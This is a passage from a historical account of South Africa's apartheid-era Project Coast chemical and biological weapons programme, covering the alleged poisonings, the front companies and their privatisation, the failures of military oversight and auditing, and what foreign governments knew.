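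The attempt to kill Frank Chikane, a clergyman and anti-apartheid leader, in April 1989 has the strongest evidence of a link to RRL. Immelman testified that he gave paraoxon, a nerve poison, to men later identified as police officers and told them how to use it. His list has an entry for paraoxon that month. Evidence at the trial suggested that paraoxon made Chikane ill, but Gould and Folb, writing in 2002, considered this unproved. Adriaan Vlok, a former Minister of Law and Order, and four former police officers pleaded guilty in 2007 to attempting to murder him. Their pleas settled the question of police involvement, but the evidence for RRL's part is still mainly Immelman's testimony and list. The court had acquitted Basson of the attempt in 2001. The Irish Times' *South Africa’s germ warfare doctor acquitted* reported that he denied responsibility for assassinations and said he had only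 followed orders from senior members of the government.

Another case concerns Namibia, which South Africa then ruled, shortly before its first democratic election in 1989. Pieter Botes, a CCB operative, testified that his commander gave him cholera bacteria and ordered him to infect people in refugee camps of SWAPO, the Namibian liberation movement. Botes said his men carried out the order but nobody fell ill. The Verkope list supports part of his story, because it shows that RRL was supplying cholera bacteria at the time. Botes also said he had received yellow fever virus, which is hard to reconcile with the RRL scientists' denials that they ever worked on viruses. Gould and Folb nevertheless accept that someone used biological agents at least once to try to harm a whole community. The trial never fully tested this allegation, because Judge Hartzenberg ruled that an amnesty covered Basson's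 actions in Namibia.

The evidence for the other cases is weaker.

| Alleged target | Date | Source of the allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in northern Namibia | Between 1983 and 1986 | Danie Phaal, who said he gave the poison | Judge found Phaal unreliable and acquitted Basson |
| Three unidentified captives | Early or mid-1980s | Kobus Bothma, a military doctor, and Johan Theron, a covert operator | Judge found their accounts contradictory and acquitted Basson |
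| Victor de Fonseca, a Special Forces soldier | 1986 | Phaal | Judge found no evidence of poisoning and acquitted Basson |
| Ronnie Kasrils and Pallo Jordan, ANC leaders in exile | 1987 or 1988 | Jan Lourens and Trevor Floyd, a covert operator | Not carried out; judge dropped the charge because the court lacked jurisdiction |
| People at an ANC meeting | 1989 | Odendaal, who said he supplied salmonella and later heard that people fell ill | Unproved |
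| Dullah Omar, an ANC leader | 1989 | Abram van Zyl, a CCB operative | Not carried out; judge acquitted Basson |

The most serious allegation is that Theron killed hundreds of captured SWAPO fighters with overdoses of anaesthetic drugs, as he himself testified. Judge Hartzenberg believed the soldiers' accounts of the killings they had carried out, but found that they had falsely named Basson as the supplier of the drugs to avoid prosecution. Theron dated the first killings to 1979 or 1980, before Project Coast existed. The drugs were ordinary medical products that did not have to come from RRL. The prosecution did not prove a link between Project Coast and the killing of SWAPO prisoners.

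## How the front companies worked

The scientists at Delta G and RRL officially worked for private firms. Gould and Folb give several reasons why the SADF set up companies instead of keeping the scientists in a military laboratory, where Delta G began. South Africa was under an arms embargo, and a private firm could buy equipment and chemicals abroad more easily than the army could. Its scientists could stay in touch with foreign colleagues, and it could pay them more than the military did. A company also hid the SADF's part in the work.

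The cover brought foreigners into RRL. Odendaal said that consultants from a British chemical engineering firm worked on the plans for RRL's larger plant. An Austrian researcher studied farm pesticides at RRL, but he may have known what kind of laboratory it was, because he received some results from its experiments with poisoned drinks.

Buying abroad was riskier. Delta G used Organochem, a procurement firm that Basson had set up with Jerry Brandt, an experienced sanctions-buster, in charge. In 1990 American authorities arrested Brandt and a colleague for trying to export microchip-making equipment to Hungary, and both pleaded guilty. Basson paid Brandt's fare back to the United States and went with him to court, although, as Gould notes, this could have exposed the project.

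### The authorised companies and the firms around them

Only the Minister of Defence could authorise a front company, and he approved three: Delta G, RRL and Infladel. Infladel passed money from the SADF's secret fund to the other two. It also handled their security and ran the project's technical library. The library had a computer link to American databases at a time when only one other institution in South Africa had anything similar. Jan Lourens, whose wife was the librarian, said the name Infladel was short for *in flagrante delicto*, "caught in the act". Infladel closed in 1990, and two other firms took over its information work and its accounts.

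Several private firms also worked for the project. Knobel testified that the Co-ordinating Management Committee had not authorised them as fronts, although they depended on SADF contracts.

| Company | Status | Work for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Delta G | Authorised front | Chemical research and production |
| RRL | Authorised front | Biological research and animal tests |
| Infladel | Authorised front | Money, security and information |
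| Protechnik | Private | Testing protective clothing, for which it made small amounts of chemical agents |
| Lifestyle Management | Private | Studying how protective suits affected soldiers in African conditions |
| Technotek | Private | Protective clothing |
| Systems Research and Development | Private | Electronics and police equipment; also assassination weapons, by Lourens's account |
| Organochem | Private | Buying chemicals and equipment |
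| Intramex | Private | Reselling Delta G's tear gas to Armscor |

Some of this work was plainly defensive. Brian Davey, who helped found Lifestyle Management, had realised that protective suits designed for northern Europe were unsuitable for African heat. Gould and Folb found no evidence that he knew of the offensive programme.

Most of the men who ran these firms came from the Special Operations Unit, a medical unit under Basson's command that supported Special Forces. Hennie Jordaan, the Delta G chemist, once saw a photograph at Philip Mijburgh's home of Basson, Mijburgh, Swanepoel, Lourens and others posing together in an army camp, and realised that the same group had gone on to run the companies. Gould writes that Basson set up the private firms without consulting Knobel or any other senior officer. This arrangement kept the programme secret within a group of friends, but it also gave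 them the contracts.

### Cover business

RRL described itself as a contract laboratory for pharmacological, agricultural, veterinary and medical research. This was partly true. RRL studied antibiotics for pharmaceutical companies, and its scientists published some of their work in professional journals. Gould and Folb put private work at about 15 percent of RRL's projects. Schalk van Rensburg, who was responsible for most of the private work, said its share grew from 5 percent to about 30 percent but that it never took up more than a tenth of the budget. Goosen's count of the seized files gives 13 percent.

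RRL was not very convincing as a business. It did not adopt Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for laboratory studies, until shortly before its privatisation in 1991, and this delay made its services hard to sell. Competitors might well have doubted that its sales paid for its buildings. Van Rensburg said he had worked out that the commercial research was a cover.

Delta G made a herbicide for sugar cane in a facility originally designed to treat its waste. Its factory was among other chemical firms in Midrand, and RRL was near commercial agricultural facilities. RRL had to hide how many animals it killed, because an ordinary contract laboratory would have killed fewer. It built an incinerator close to the animal laboratories so that nobody could count the carcasses, even by satellite.

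Delta G also hid the identity of its products from its own workers. When raw materials arrived, staff removed all identifying marks and gave the materials code names. The finished products had code names too. The code name for methaqualone was short for "Mossgas Refinery Catalyst", which gave managers a plausible answer if the plant's operators asked what they were making.

The directors' ownership of RRL was also a pretence. The first four directors, Goosen, van Rensburg, Immelman and the administrator Dawid Spamer, received equal share certificates and at the same time each signed a share transfer form with the date and other details left blank. Whoever held the forms could complete them and take the shares. According to Gould and Folb, the directors understood that the state was paying for RRL and did not expect to profit from their shares.

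### Recruitment and what the staff knew

To start Delta G, Wouter Basson approached Willie Basson, the head of chemistry at the University of Pretoria, who was no relation. Willie Basson recalled that Wouter Basson spoke "vaguely" about a chemical threat and asked for a proposal for a defence facility. The Surgeon General then got permission from the university's rector. The first scientists therefore had reason to think they were joining a defensive project. Goosen later recruited people he knew and trusted to RRL. Delta G also took doctors from Special Forces and conscripts with scientific training.

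Both founding directors lost their posts as their companies' new facilities came into use. Willie Basson left Delta G after an allegation of fraud that Gould calls "apparently trumped-up", and later said he had already had misgivings about the programme's direction. Mijburgh, a military doctor and nephew of Defence Minister Magnus Malan, replaced him. Goosen's superiors accused him of talking recklessly at a conference and misusing money. He and the state prosecutor believed someone had set him up so that Swanepoel could take over.

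In 1987 Delta G employed 165 people, about 20 of them scientists in research, development and production. Every scientist signed a secrecy agreement and went through extensive security checks, which should have suggested a connection with the military. Most senior staff knew that Delta G was a military front, and believed that it worked on crowd control and chemical defence. Others knew less:

- Corrie Botha, the production manager, received raw materials and a procedure, and put the finished product in whichever warehouse he was told to use. Nobody told him what he was making, but he could often work it out.
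- Gerald Cadwell, who scaled up the tear gas, thought the company worked on tear gas and not on lethal agents. While clearing up after a fire in December 1984 he found a bottle of sodium cyanide and "nearly died of shock on the spot".
- Lucia Steenkamp, a junior scientist, was doing AIDS research for her doctorate. From 1989 she reported every four months to Basson, who had been introduced to her as a representative of Armscor. She took him for a client and did not know that he belonged to the SADF or that the SADF was behind Delta G.

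Cadwell's discovery is weaker evidence of lethal work than his reaction suggests, because sodium cyanide is also an ordinary industrial chemical. He stayed at the company and later made most of its CR. Gould and Folb use Steenkamp's case to show that staff could remain unaware of the military connection, but she did suspect a link to the military, though not that it was her employer. She thought Armscor was paying for her doctorate and had classified her work, and she had heard that Mijburgh was Malan's nephew. She told Gould that she had never questioned why an arms corporation would be interested in AIDS.

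What outsiders knew is less clear. Gould and Folb call the real business of both companies an "open secret" among Afrikaans scientists, a small community in which news travelled fast. Colleagues jokingly called Delta G *die geheimsinnige organisasie*, "the secretive organisation". In her later thesis, Gould cites the same joke as evidence of "at least a suspicion" that the company was not what it seemed. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, since the joke shows only that people knew Delta G had something to hide.

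The cover survived even though many scientists suspected the truth. Gould attributes this to the fear and secrecy in South African society at the time, which discouraged awkward questions. The staff had particular reason to be careful. One Delta G scientist mentioned a minor problem at work to his wife and had to answer for it the next day. He suspected that someone had bugged his house.

### The privatisation

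In 1989 the SADF wanted more distance from Delta G, so Mijburgh's company, Medchem Consolidated Investments, became its majority shareholder. In April 1990 Malan held a meeting in his Cape Town office about privatising the fronts. Those present included finance minister Barend du Plessis, the Auditor-General, Knobel and Basson. Gould and Folb write that the meeting approved a proposal by General Kat Liebenberg, the Chief of the Defence Force. But the detailed terms must have come later, because Liebenberg wanted to complete the withdrawal before Malan left office at the end of August 1991.

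Liebenberg argued that the government would find questions about Delta G difficult to answer. A buyer from the chemical industry could deduce what the factory had been doing, and no bank would lend the existing shareholders the money to buy it. He therefore proposed that the SADF cancel its contracts and pay Medchem compensation, which Medchem could use to buy out the state.

The SADF would pay 37 million rand for five years of cancelled contracts, in effect funding the purchase of the factory by Mijburgh's company. Out of this, the buyers would pay 14 million for the land and buildings and 8 million to settle a loan of 12 million. That left 15 million rand, which matches the amount that Gould and Folb say Mijburgh had in hand when he took over.

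Liebenberg made a similar proposal for RRL. He thought it essential that the new owners have a positive attitude towards the SADF. A company owned by Swanepoel would take 75 percent and an employees' trust the rest. The new owners would take over the 12.25 million rand that RRL owed the state and repay it over eight years, without interest for the first three.

RRL's shareholders received about 18 million rand in total. *How the taxpayer footed the bill for Project Coast* (Oppermann, 1997) lists what each of them had invested. Comparing those amounts with the payments Gould and Folb recorded gives a return of roughly 350 to 360 rand for every rand invested. Immelman and Spamer each received about 2.3 million rand for investments that appear to have been 6,500 rand each, and a Dutch Reformed Church minister received about 1.3 million for 3,500. Goosen and van Rensburg, two of the original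 directors, were not among those paid.

Swanepoel told the TRC that he had invested 50,000 rand and received 4 million. The lists suggest that he invested some 25,500 rand and received about 9.2 million through a company and a trust. The 50,000 rand is roughly what all the shareholders together had invested.

The SADF financed RRL without formal contracts until the 1989/90 financial year. In 1996 Dawie Fouche, an investigator for the Office for Serious Economic Offences, told a parliamentary committee that the SADF had cancelled a five-year research contract with RRL on the day RRL was privatised. Brummer (1996), in *Secret chemical war remains secret*, reported Fouche's evidence that the new owners were due 32.6 million rand in "cancellation fees". It is unclear how this sum relates to the 18 million rand paid to the shareholders. Brummer put the total gain to the project's insiders at more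 than 50 million rand, on investments of as little as 350,000 rand.

Judge Hartzenberg acquitted Basson of fraud over both sales. He found that the privatisation had been carried out openly and that the ministers had examined and approved it. He must have meant openly within the government, because Liebenberg had proposed to manage the withdrawal in secret. The finding makes it hard to call the sales theft, but it does not show that the ministers knew everything relevant. Du Plessis testified that he had relied on the Auditor-General and that nobody had told him Mijburgh was Malan's nephew. Four ministers on a committee for sensitive projects received a submission in September 1991, after the transfer had begun. P.W. Botha had left office two years before the submission, which weakens two military analysts' argument that the committee was window dressing because its members were not close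 to him.

If the SADF wanted to keep its secret, it had a reasonable case for selling to insiders, since a stranger would have asked what the laboratories had been for. The need for secrecy does not explain why the insiders had to make a profit. The Department of Agriculture later bought RRL, so the state ended up owning one of the sites again.

### What a company added to military secrecy

Forming companies allowed the project to hide from other parts of the state, beyond the precautions an army laboratory could also have taken, such as removing labels, locking its filing cabinets and telling its staff as little as possible. The army wanted Delta G's tear gas, and Armscor was to buy it for the army, but Basson said that Armscor was not supposed to know who made it. Intramex therefore bought the gas from Delta G and sold it to Armscor. One branch of the military was supplying another through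 a private intermediary, with a charge added for the intermediary's costs.

The commercial work may also have made it easier for the scientists to accept their weapons work. Gould argues that they could keep a clear conscience by weighing the good done by animal vaccines against the harm done by assassination weapons. She recalls Immelman saying that Basson used to tell them that the person who fires a gun, not the arms dealer, is responsible for its misuse. This comparison suited company employees because it let them see themselves as suppliers and the security forces as customers.

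The companies' business habits also created risks that the SADF did not control. Brandt could not find an ingredient for MDMA, so he asked Delta G's marketing manager, Barry Pithey, to have it made. Pithey produced it in his garage with help from Jordaan and Koekemoer. According to Jordaan, the scientists hoped to earn some money on the side. A fire nearly destroyed the house, and Mijburgh accused Pithey of endangering the project's security.

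Protechnik existed to test protective equipment, but Lourens, who ran it, told the TRC that his business partner had found a foreign customer who wanted a chemical weapon. They developed a prototype and showed it to the customer but, by Lourens's account, never delivered it. An officer in charge of an army laboratory would have had a duty to report such a request to a superior, but Lourens ran a private company and said he had told nobody in the military.

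## The committee and auditors who were meant to control the project

Formally, the SADF had several ways to control its front companies and the officer who ran them. A committee of generals approved the budget, auditors checked the accounts, a technical group planned the research and a security officer guarded the secrets. A defensive mandate relies on people like these to check what a laboratory's work is for. The TRC's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, a chapter of the commission's final report, lists careful auditing and reliable accountability among the requirements of a defensive programme. The TRC concluded that Project Coast met none of the requirements.

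### Two chains of command

The formal chain ran from the Minister of Defence down to Basson.

| Office | Holder | Formal role |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Defence | Magnus Malan until August 1991 | Appointed the committee and approved the front companies every year |
| Chief of the Defence Force | Viljoen, then Geldenhuys, Liebenberg and Meiring | Chaired the committee |
| Co-ordinating Management Committee | Senior officers | Approved the project's goals and budget |
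| Surgeon General, as Project Manager | Nieuwoudt until 1988, then Knobel | Answered to the committee for the project |
| Project Officer | Wouter Basson until early 1993, then Ben Steyn | Ran the project and served as the committee's secretary |

The committee included the heads of finance and military intelligence. The chiefs of the army and air force and the commander of Special Forces joined later, and officials from Armscor and the Auditor-General's office sometimes attended. As secretary, Basson handled all the committee's paperwork and was its only direct link to the companies. Its members therefore learned about the project mainly from Basson, whom they were supervising.

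Basson had a second commander. According to Gould and Folb, he came under the operational control of the head of Special Forces in March 1981, months before Malan approved Project Coast, and that office authorised all his military activities. Other users of the project's products could also instruct him directly, including the minister, the army chief, the police commissioner and the head of the National Intelligence Service. At his bail hearing in 1997, Basson said he sometimes did not see Knobel for two or three months. During that time he took orders from Special Forces or military intelligence, and he never told Knobel about them.

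Malan encouraged this. At a meeting of security chiefs in 1987, he had Basson give a briefing on CR and told any service that wanted some to contact Basson directly. Knobel, who was standing in for Nieuwoudt, was surprised to hear the project discussed so widely. When he objected afterwards, Nieuwoudt told him the minister had made his decision. Gould regards this meeting as the precedent for Basson's unusual position, but Basson had already been linked to Special Forces for six years.

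Knobel said he later complained to Geldenhuys about the competing lines of command, but nothing changed. The lines then converged on Kat Liebenberg, who had commanded Special Forces before heading the army and then the whole SADF. That last post made him chairman of the committee. Knobel admitted in court that Liebenberg sometimes adjourned its meetings to talk to Basson in private.

### What the committee asked

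Once the companies were running, the committee met mainly to approve the yearly budget. Knobel told the TRC that the committee would agree to a broad goal, such as a study of the known lethal chemical weapons, and ask what it required. The technical group would then estimate the staff and laboratories needed and return with a budget. The generals could therefore approve a study without asking who wanted the results.

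Knobel said that the members lacked the scientific background for more detail and that the project had studied a vast number of chemicals. Gould replies that, judging by the companies' technical reports, the companies considered only a few for use as weapons. Members also didn't need to know chemistry to ask why the army wanted a ton of Ecstasy. The TRC found that the committee knew about the large-scale production of Ecstasy and methaqualone but did not try to find out the reasons for it. The committee did sometimes make specific decisions. At the end of 1991, it sent Basson to Croatia to buy another 500 kilograms of methaqualone.

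It is unclear how often the committee met. Knobel said that it usually met once a year, but Basson drafted a letter in 1992 stating that it met two or three times a year. Gould and Folb could not verify that it met at all before 1992. The minutes Gould used to compile her list of members all date from January 1993 or later.

The committee relied on Basson even when it wanted to check his work. In January 1994 it instructed Knobel to make sure that the project's technical records had been copied correctly to optical disks and that the paper originals had been destroyed. Basson had retired but was still working on the project as a reservist. In the TRC's *Special Hearing* (1998), Knobel testified that he had carried out the instruction by asking Basson, who assured him that both tasks were complete. Nobody examined the disks. In 1997 many of the supposedly destroyed papers turned up in the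 trunks, and Knobel agreed at the hearing that Basson had lied.

Knobel said the scientific details were the responsibility of the Technical Working Group, made up of Basson, the companies' managing directors and some of their scientists. Basson was its only constant member. The others changed from meeting to meeting, which Knobel said was to stop scientists from learning about each other's projects. Many of the scientists who testified at the trial had never heard of the group, and some from RRL told Gould and Folb that they seldom met Basson. Gould and Folb conclude that the group existed only in name, which would mean the committee had no scientific advice except Basson's.

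### Money and audits

Major Hercules Orffer of military intelligence, who transferred the project's money abroad, described the procedure in court. Basson would call from his car phone to say he was on his way. Orffer waited in civilian clothes outside the intelligence headquarters in Pretoria until Basson pulled up, handed him a brown envelope and drove off. The envelope contained the transfer instructions, which needed only Basson's signature to move millions of rand.

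Basson had told the TRC that Knobel authorised the spending in writing and that he himself had no signing powers. General Badenhorst, who became Chief of Staff Intelligence in April 1989, recalled that either Knobel's or Basson's signature was enough. In all three accounts, one officer could send the money, and none mentions a check on what it was spent on.

Brigadier Hein Pfeil, who audited secret projects for military intelligence from 1984 to 1988, checked that the transfer papers had the correct signatures and that spending stayed within the budget. He never saw an invoice or proof of payment. He did not know exactly what Basson was buying, so he could not check whether it had arrived. Pfeil compared the office equipment at Infladel, the front company that handled the money, with the SADF's records. He did not count the scientific equipment or the chemical and biological agents at RRL,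 and he did not audit Delta G. His audits could not have detected the poisons that RRL later gave to the police.

Pierre Theron, the external auditor appointed by the Auditor-General, did not inspect the facilities either. He relied on Basson's explanations and on documents from Basson or military intelligence. He trusted the documents because Knobel had signed them. But Knobel said that everything he knew about the programme came from Basson, and once a year Theron and Basson visited Knobel to assure him that the finances were in order. Theron told the court that in secret deals the project officer had to be above reproach, because an auditor usually had only his word to go on.

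The internal audit later became even less independent. By 1991 the minister's list of approved front companies included D. John Truter Financial Consultants. This firm passed the state's money on to the other companies and was also responsible for the project's internal audit, so it was checking payments it had handled itself. Another auditor, André Bezuidenhout, later took over at the suggestion of the Chief of Staff Finance.

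By Basson's account, he and Theron discovered in 1989 that military intelligence had transferred some incorrect amounts and that some transfers were not fully traceable. To fix this, they agreed that Basson, whose own spending the records covered, should ask to handle the foreign transactions alone, under the "supervision" of military intelligence's finance department.

The SADF's Inspector-General, who was outside this arrangement, once asked for an independent audit of the project's books. Knobel testified that Basson advised the committee against it on security grounds. Gould and Folb give no date for the request and no indication that the audit took place.

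### The security officer

Secret SADF projects normally had a security officer, who vetted staff, controlled access to documents and advised on untraceable payments. General Dirk Verbeek, the head of counter-intelligence from 1988 to early 1993, testified that this officer had to know everything about the project, including its foreign bank accounts, who could sign for them and which companies were involved. The officer therefore qualified for full access under the need-to-know rule that kept information from others.

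Johan Theron, Project Coast's senior intelligence officer (not to be confused with the auditor), testified that he had no access to Basson's transactions. The security officer also reported to Basson and so was in a poor position to challenge him.

A security committee was responsible for protecting the project as a whole. Badenhorst was a member because of his post, but he said he never attended a meeting, even though the SADF was selling its front companies at the time and their secrets were especially vulnerable. Gould and Folb think this committee probably existed only on paper.

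### Attempts at correction

When Badenhorst took over military intelligence in 1989, he found that the officers running secret projects received their annual budgets and spent them as they saw fit. He required them to justify all spending in detail before he would authorise it. He also gave three members of the Auditor-General's staff free access to the secret accounts and ordered full audits. But Project Coast belonged to the military's medical service, and Badenhorst could not impose these controls on it.

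Badenhorst told Geldenhuys that he would not accept responsibility for money he could not trace. In June 1990 Geldenhuys transferred control of the budget to the Chief of Staff Finance, which relieved Badenhorst of the responsibility but gave the new controller no better information. Badenhorst was also a member of the Co-ordinating Management Committee, where he could have raised his concerns with the men who had the power to act on them. He never attended its meetings because, he said, he was too busy investigating the Civil Co-operation Bureau.

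Vice-Admiral Paul Murray became Chief of Staff Finance in November 1990. His office was supposed to sign every SADF contract, but it had none on file for Project Coast and still had to pay the bills. He testified that he noticed the poor financial control soon after his appointment, but the first letter to Knobel that Gould and Folb record is dated 2 July 1992, about 20 months after he took the post. Basson answered it with a list of outstanding contracts. When Murray asked for the contracts, he received excuses, including that they were in a safe "somewhere" and that the only person who could get them was abroad.

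On 24 September 1992 Murray asked again, and this time he also requested the committee's minutes. The Auditor-General's office was also worried and had failed to obtain them. Liebenberg, Murray and the head of military intelligence questioned Knobel at a meeting later that year. In a letter drafted by Basson and signed on 10 November, Knobel confirmed that the minutes existed but argued that there was no point in reading them, and referred Murray to the budget and the audit reports. Murray could not obtain the minutes even though his post entitled him to a seat on the committee. He learned only at the end of 1992 that military intelligence was already investigating alleged irregularities in the project.

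In his defence, Knobel told the TRC that he had been "totally dependant" on the Chief of Staff Finance on financial matters. Yet Murray had been trying to get the information from Knobel, who had let Basson write the replies.

Jan Lourens warned about assassination weapons. He told the TRC that shortly before leaving Protechnik he asked Knobel whether he knew about the poison "applicators" that the project's people were making. Lourens said Knobel replied that offensive work was not his project and that Basson had another reporting line for it. A lawyer friend then arranged a meeting with the Minister of Defence, Roelf Meyer, but Meyer would not see Lourens and sent him back to Knobel, who refused to discuss it and sent him to Liebenberg. Lourens recalled Liebenberg saying, "You must remember those toys are mine, I want them back."

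Lourens buried the weapons on his farm instead, and investigators dug them up in 1997. This supports his claim that the weapons existed, but the evidence for Liebenberg's remark is Lourens's word, and he was applying for amnesty and had an interest in showing that his superiors had approved. Gould and Folb date the conversation with Knobel to 1993, although Knobel told the TRC that Meyer was no longer the minister in January of that year. Either the year is wrong or Lourens misremembered Meyer's position.

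Goosen had also told Knobel about irregularities at RRL. Parliament had no more success. Oppermann reported that General Georg Meiring, the chief of the new defence force, refused in 1996 to give a special parliamentary committee information about the project. Meiring had chaired the Co-ordinating Management Committee when it closed Project Coast.

### Failed oversight or deliberate deniability?

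Knobel told the TRC that by February 1994 there were "definite indications that Dr Basson had acted outside the mandate of the project". The TRC partly supported this view. It found that everyone depended on Basson, and that the military command, above all Knobel, had been "grossly negligent" in funding work it made no effort to understand. But it did not decide between negligence and complicity, writing that Basson had either ignored the senior officers' authority or acted with their collusion.

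Murray's letters fit Knobel's explanation well. Murray wanted to supervise the project, and Basson's replies kept him from doing so. But Knobel weakened his explanation in court by admitting that Basson had in effect been given the money and told to produce results, and that the SADF condoned lying, stealing and bribery when necessary. One of the few rules Knobel could recall was that Basson must not carry chemicals on commercial airlines. It is hard to act outside a mandate this broad. The committee also seems not to have been very alarmed. In December 1994, ten months after Knobel became concerned, it approved a payment of 240,000 rand to Basson for travel and living expenses.

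Judge Hartzenberg considered the arrangement properly authorised. He summarised the committee's instructions to Basson as "We give the money. You bring the product." Basson could buy on the black market, pay bribes or even steal, as long as he did not enrich himself, and the committee did not want to know the details. South Africa was under sanctions, and a foreign bank might have frozen the money if it had discovered that the SADF was involved. The judge therefore found it natural that Basson used other people's accounts and false documents.

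This is a good explanation for the brown envelopes and the secret foreign accounts, but it does not explain why Murray could not see contracts that his own office was supposed to sign, or why nobody counted the agents at RRL, a short drive from military headquarters. Someone could have counted them without revealing anything to a Swiss bank. Enforcing the ban on self-enrichment also required somebody to check what Basson did with the money. But Hartzenberg had to decide whether Basson was guilty of fraud, so he could acquit him without finding that the supervision was adequate.

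Gould and Folb think the supervision was probably weak on purpose. In a 2000 article, they emphasised how poor management had allowed Basson to influence the programme's direction. In their 2002 study, published after Murray gave evidence in February 2001, they doubt that Basson could have evaded so many controls by himself. They think his superiors, including the minister, probably agreed to minimal checks so that they could plausibly deny knowledge of the work. Gould adds that Basson's reports to political leaders, and the project's other military papers, are so consistently vague that the vagueness was probably deliberate.

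When commissions of inquiry began investigating the police and military, Knobel and Basson argued that the project's payment system was unlikely to survive an investigation. From 1992 they planned to have Truter's firm place orders on behalf of foreign companies and pretend to export the products, while delivering them to the SADF. The money would come from foreign accounts. This would have made it harder for both South African investigators and foreign governments to connect the work to the military.

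There is no known order to keep the generals ignorant, and the same evidence could reflect ordinary military secrecy. Pfeil said he audited every top-secret project the same way, so the weak audits of the mid-1980s were not designed specially for Project Coast. Badenhorst and Murray also tried to strengthen the controls, which makes it unlikely that all the senior officers had agreed to weaken them. Deniability most convincingly explains the assassination weapons. If Lourens was telling the truth, Liebenberg already knew about them, and Knobel knew enough to say that they belonged to somebody else. The judge's explanation for the money spent abroad is at least as good as deniability.

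These explanations call for different reforms. If Basson had escaped his superiors' control, the SADF could have required more detailed reports, a second signature on transfers and a scientific adviser independent of him. Murray would probably have used such reports. If Basson's superiors wanted to remain ignorant, more reports would have achieved little, because they could have asked for vague ones or ignored detailed ones. The SADF would then have needed inspectors from outside the chain of command, with the right to enter the laboratories, count what was there and report to someone who had not approved the work. If the judge was right, there was less to fix, but the committee could still have limited the secrecy to Basson's foreign dealings and let Murray read the contracts.

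Reporting concerns to superiors who would rather not know still has some value, because it makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. Lourens's visit to Knobel led to no action at the time. Five years later, the TRC found that Knobel had known about the murder weapons and had refused to deal with the concerns people raised with him.

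## What foreign governments knew and what South Africa declared

Other governments might also have restrained Project Coast. Gould argues that the United States knew enough to detect the programme years before it objected, and that it kept quiet because confronting South Africa would have been politically inconvenient. She suggests that silence was the "most significant contribution" other states made to the programme.

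### What American officials had heard

In early May 1981 Wouter Basson attended a conference in San Antonio, Texas, where he spoke privately with William Augerson, a senior health official at the US Department of Defense. Basson wrote in his notes that Augerson considered chemical attack "an ideal tactical weapon against terrorist organisations". Augerson disputed this. He told Gould that a doctor claiming to work for "South African Airlines" had offered him stories about chemical and biological weapons among Soviet-allied forces in Angola, and that he had asked questions but given no advice. After the conversation with the doctor, Augerson reported it to a military medical intelligence agency.

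Gould reasonably concludes that American intelligence knew of South Africa's interest in these weapons from the beginning, but Augerson could not have reported a weapons programme. Gould places the conference after the minister approved Project Coast, although Viljoen did not fund even the feasibility study until August. Basson had also talked about a Soviet threat, not South African plans.

General Chris Thirion, a former deputy head of military intelligence, recalled that in about 1985 or 1986 a CIA officer asked him whether Basson had replaced Lothar Neethling as "the main brain in CBW" (chemical and biological warfare). The officer evidently assumed that South Africa was working on CBW and had a good idea who led it. Thirion answered that Basson was involved in countermeasures. This is one man's memory after some 15 years, but it suggests that the CIA was following Basson's career and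 received the official defensive explanation when it asked.

Daan Goosen, RRL's first managing director, said he visited American laboratories in the early 1980s and did not hide his connection with the South African programme. He also said he gave plans of RRL to the Food and Drug Administration in 1984 or 1985 and discussed RRL's research on antidotes to nerve agents. If so, an American agency had the plans at about the time the laboratory opened, but it also had a defensive explanation for them.

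Two men in California claimed to have been FBI informers from 1985. They said a South African trade attaché, Gideon Bouwer, had boasted of acquiring biological weapons with the help of Larry Ford, an American gynaecologist. Knobel confirmed that Ford had been a consultant to Project Coast. Gould found no evidence that Ford supplied any cultures, and South African scientists who tested his supposedly poisoned samples found only common fungi.

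Burgess and Purkitt's *The Rollback of South Africa's Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2001), the study that Gould criticised for relying on Tom Mangold, adds that a 1989 CIA report listed South Africa among the countries that had developed and stockpiled chemical weapons. In 1991 American embassy staff learned at an arms show that South Africa was making gas masks and protective suits. An American delegation later visited Protechnik, which tested such equipment.

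American officials therefore had good reason to ask harder questions by the mid-1980s, but none of this evidence shows that they knew RRL was preparing poisons for assassination. No treaty in force prohibited South Africa from making chemical weapons, so a formal accusation would have required evidence of offensive biological work. Most of what the Americans saw or heard concerned protective suits, antidotes and the Soviet threat.

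Gould makes a similar claim about Britain and Switzerland. The evidence about Britain is thin. Burgess and Purkitt repeat Mangold's statement that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, opened a file on Basson after a conference in Belgium. Swiss intelligence did have contacts with South Africa, and Jürg Jacomet, an arms dealer who passed himself off as a Swiss agent, worked with Basson. In 1999 a Swiss parliamentary committee rejected press claims that the intelligence chief, Peter Regli, had helped develop the weapons, but criticised him for trusting Jacomet too easily.

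One allegation of American help is misleading. Burgess and Purkitt report that the US Centers for Disease Control sent Ebola and other dangerous viruses to South Africa in 1984. According to Gould, the agency's shipments went to the National Virology Institute, whose director worked openly and had no connection with biological warfare.

### Reasons for the silence

Gould's explanation depends largely on the Cold War. South Africa was fighting Soviet-armed forces in Angola, and Western intelligence services wanted to know what it learned there. Ships carrying oil to Europe and America sailed around its coast, and it and Russia together produced about 90 percent of the world's platinum-group metals. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, was more tolerant of the apartheid government than its predecessor. In January 1983 it allowed companies to sell certain industrial and chemical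 equipment to the South African military and police without a licence.

These were reasons to avoid a quarrel, but they do not prove that anyone in Washington recognised a breach of the BWC and decided to ignore it. Gould cites no document recording such a decision. American policy was not uniformly lenient either, since Congress passed sanctions in 1986 against the administration's wishes.

Burgess and Purkitt suggest that Washington was mainly concerned with nuclear weapons. In early 1990 the United States, with British and Israeli support, sent South Africa a strongly worded warning about its nuclear programme but put no pressure on it over chemical and biological weapons. Cuban troops were already leaving Angola by then, so the Cold War explains Washington's silence about these weapons less well in 1990 than in 1985.

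The timing of the protests supports Gould's charge of convenience. The American and British governments became insistent once they feared that the programme's secrets might reach Libya or other hostile states. They are not known to have protested earlier, when the army and police were using CR on civilians and RRL was giving poisons to police officers, though they may not have known about either.

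### The protests of 1993 to 1995

NTI dates an American and British protest to shortly after the alleged chemical attack in Mozambique in January 1992. Burgess and Purkitt say only that the incident caused concern and helped lead to a protest in 1994. Gould found no American pressure before 1993. NTI may therefore have dated the 1994 protest two years too early.

In August 1993 South Africa's Office for Serious Economic Offences told the CIA and MI6 what it knew about Basson. Burgess and Purkitt write that in November the American and British governments objected to the declaration South Africa had prepared under the BWC. The version Gould cites is dated 15 December, so the two governments may have seen a draft. Peter Goosen, an official in the foreign ministry, said the South Africans lacked the expertise to write an acceptable declaration and had asked for American and British help.

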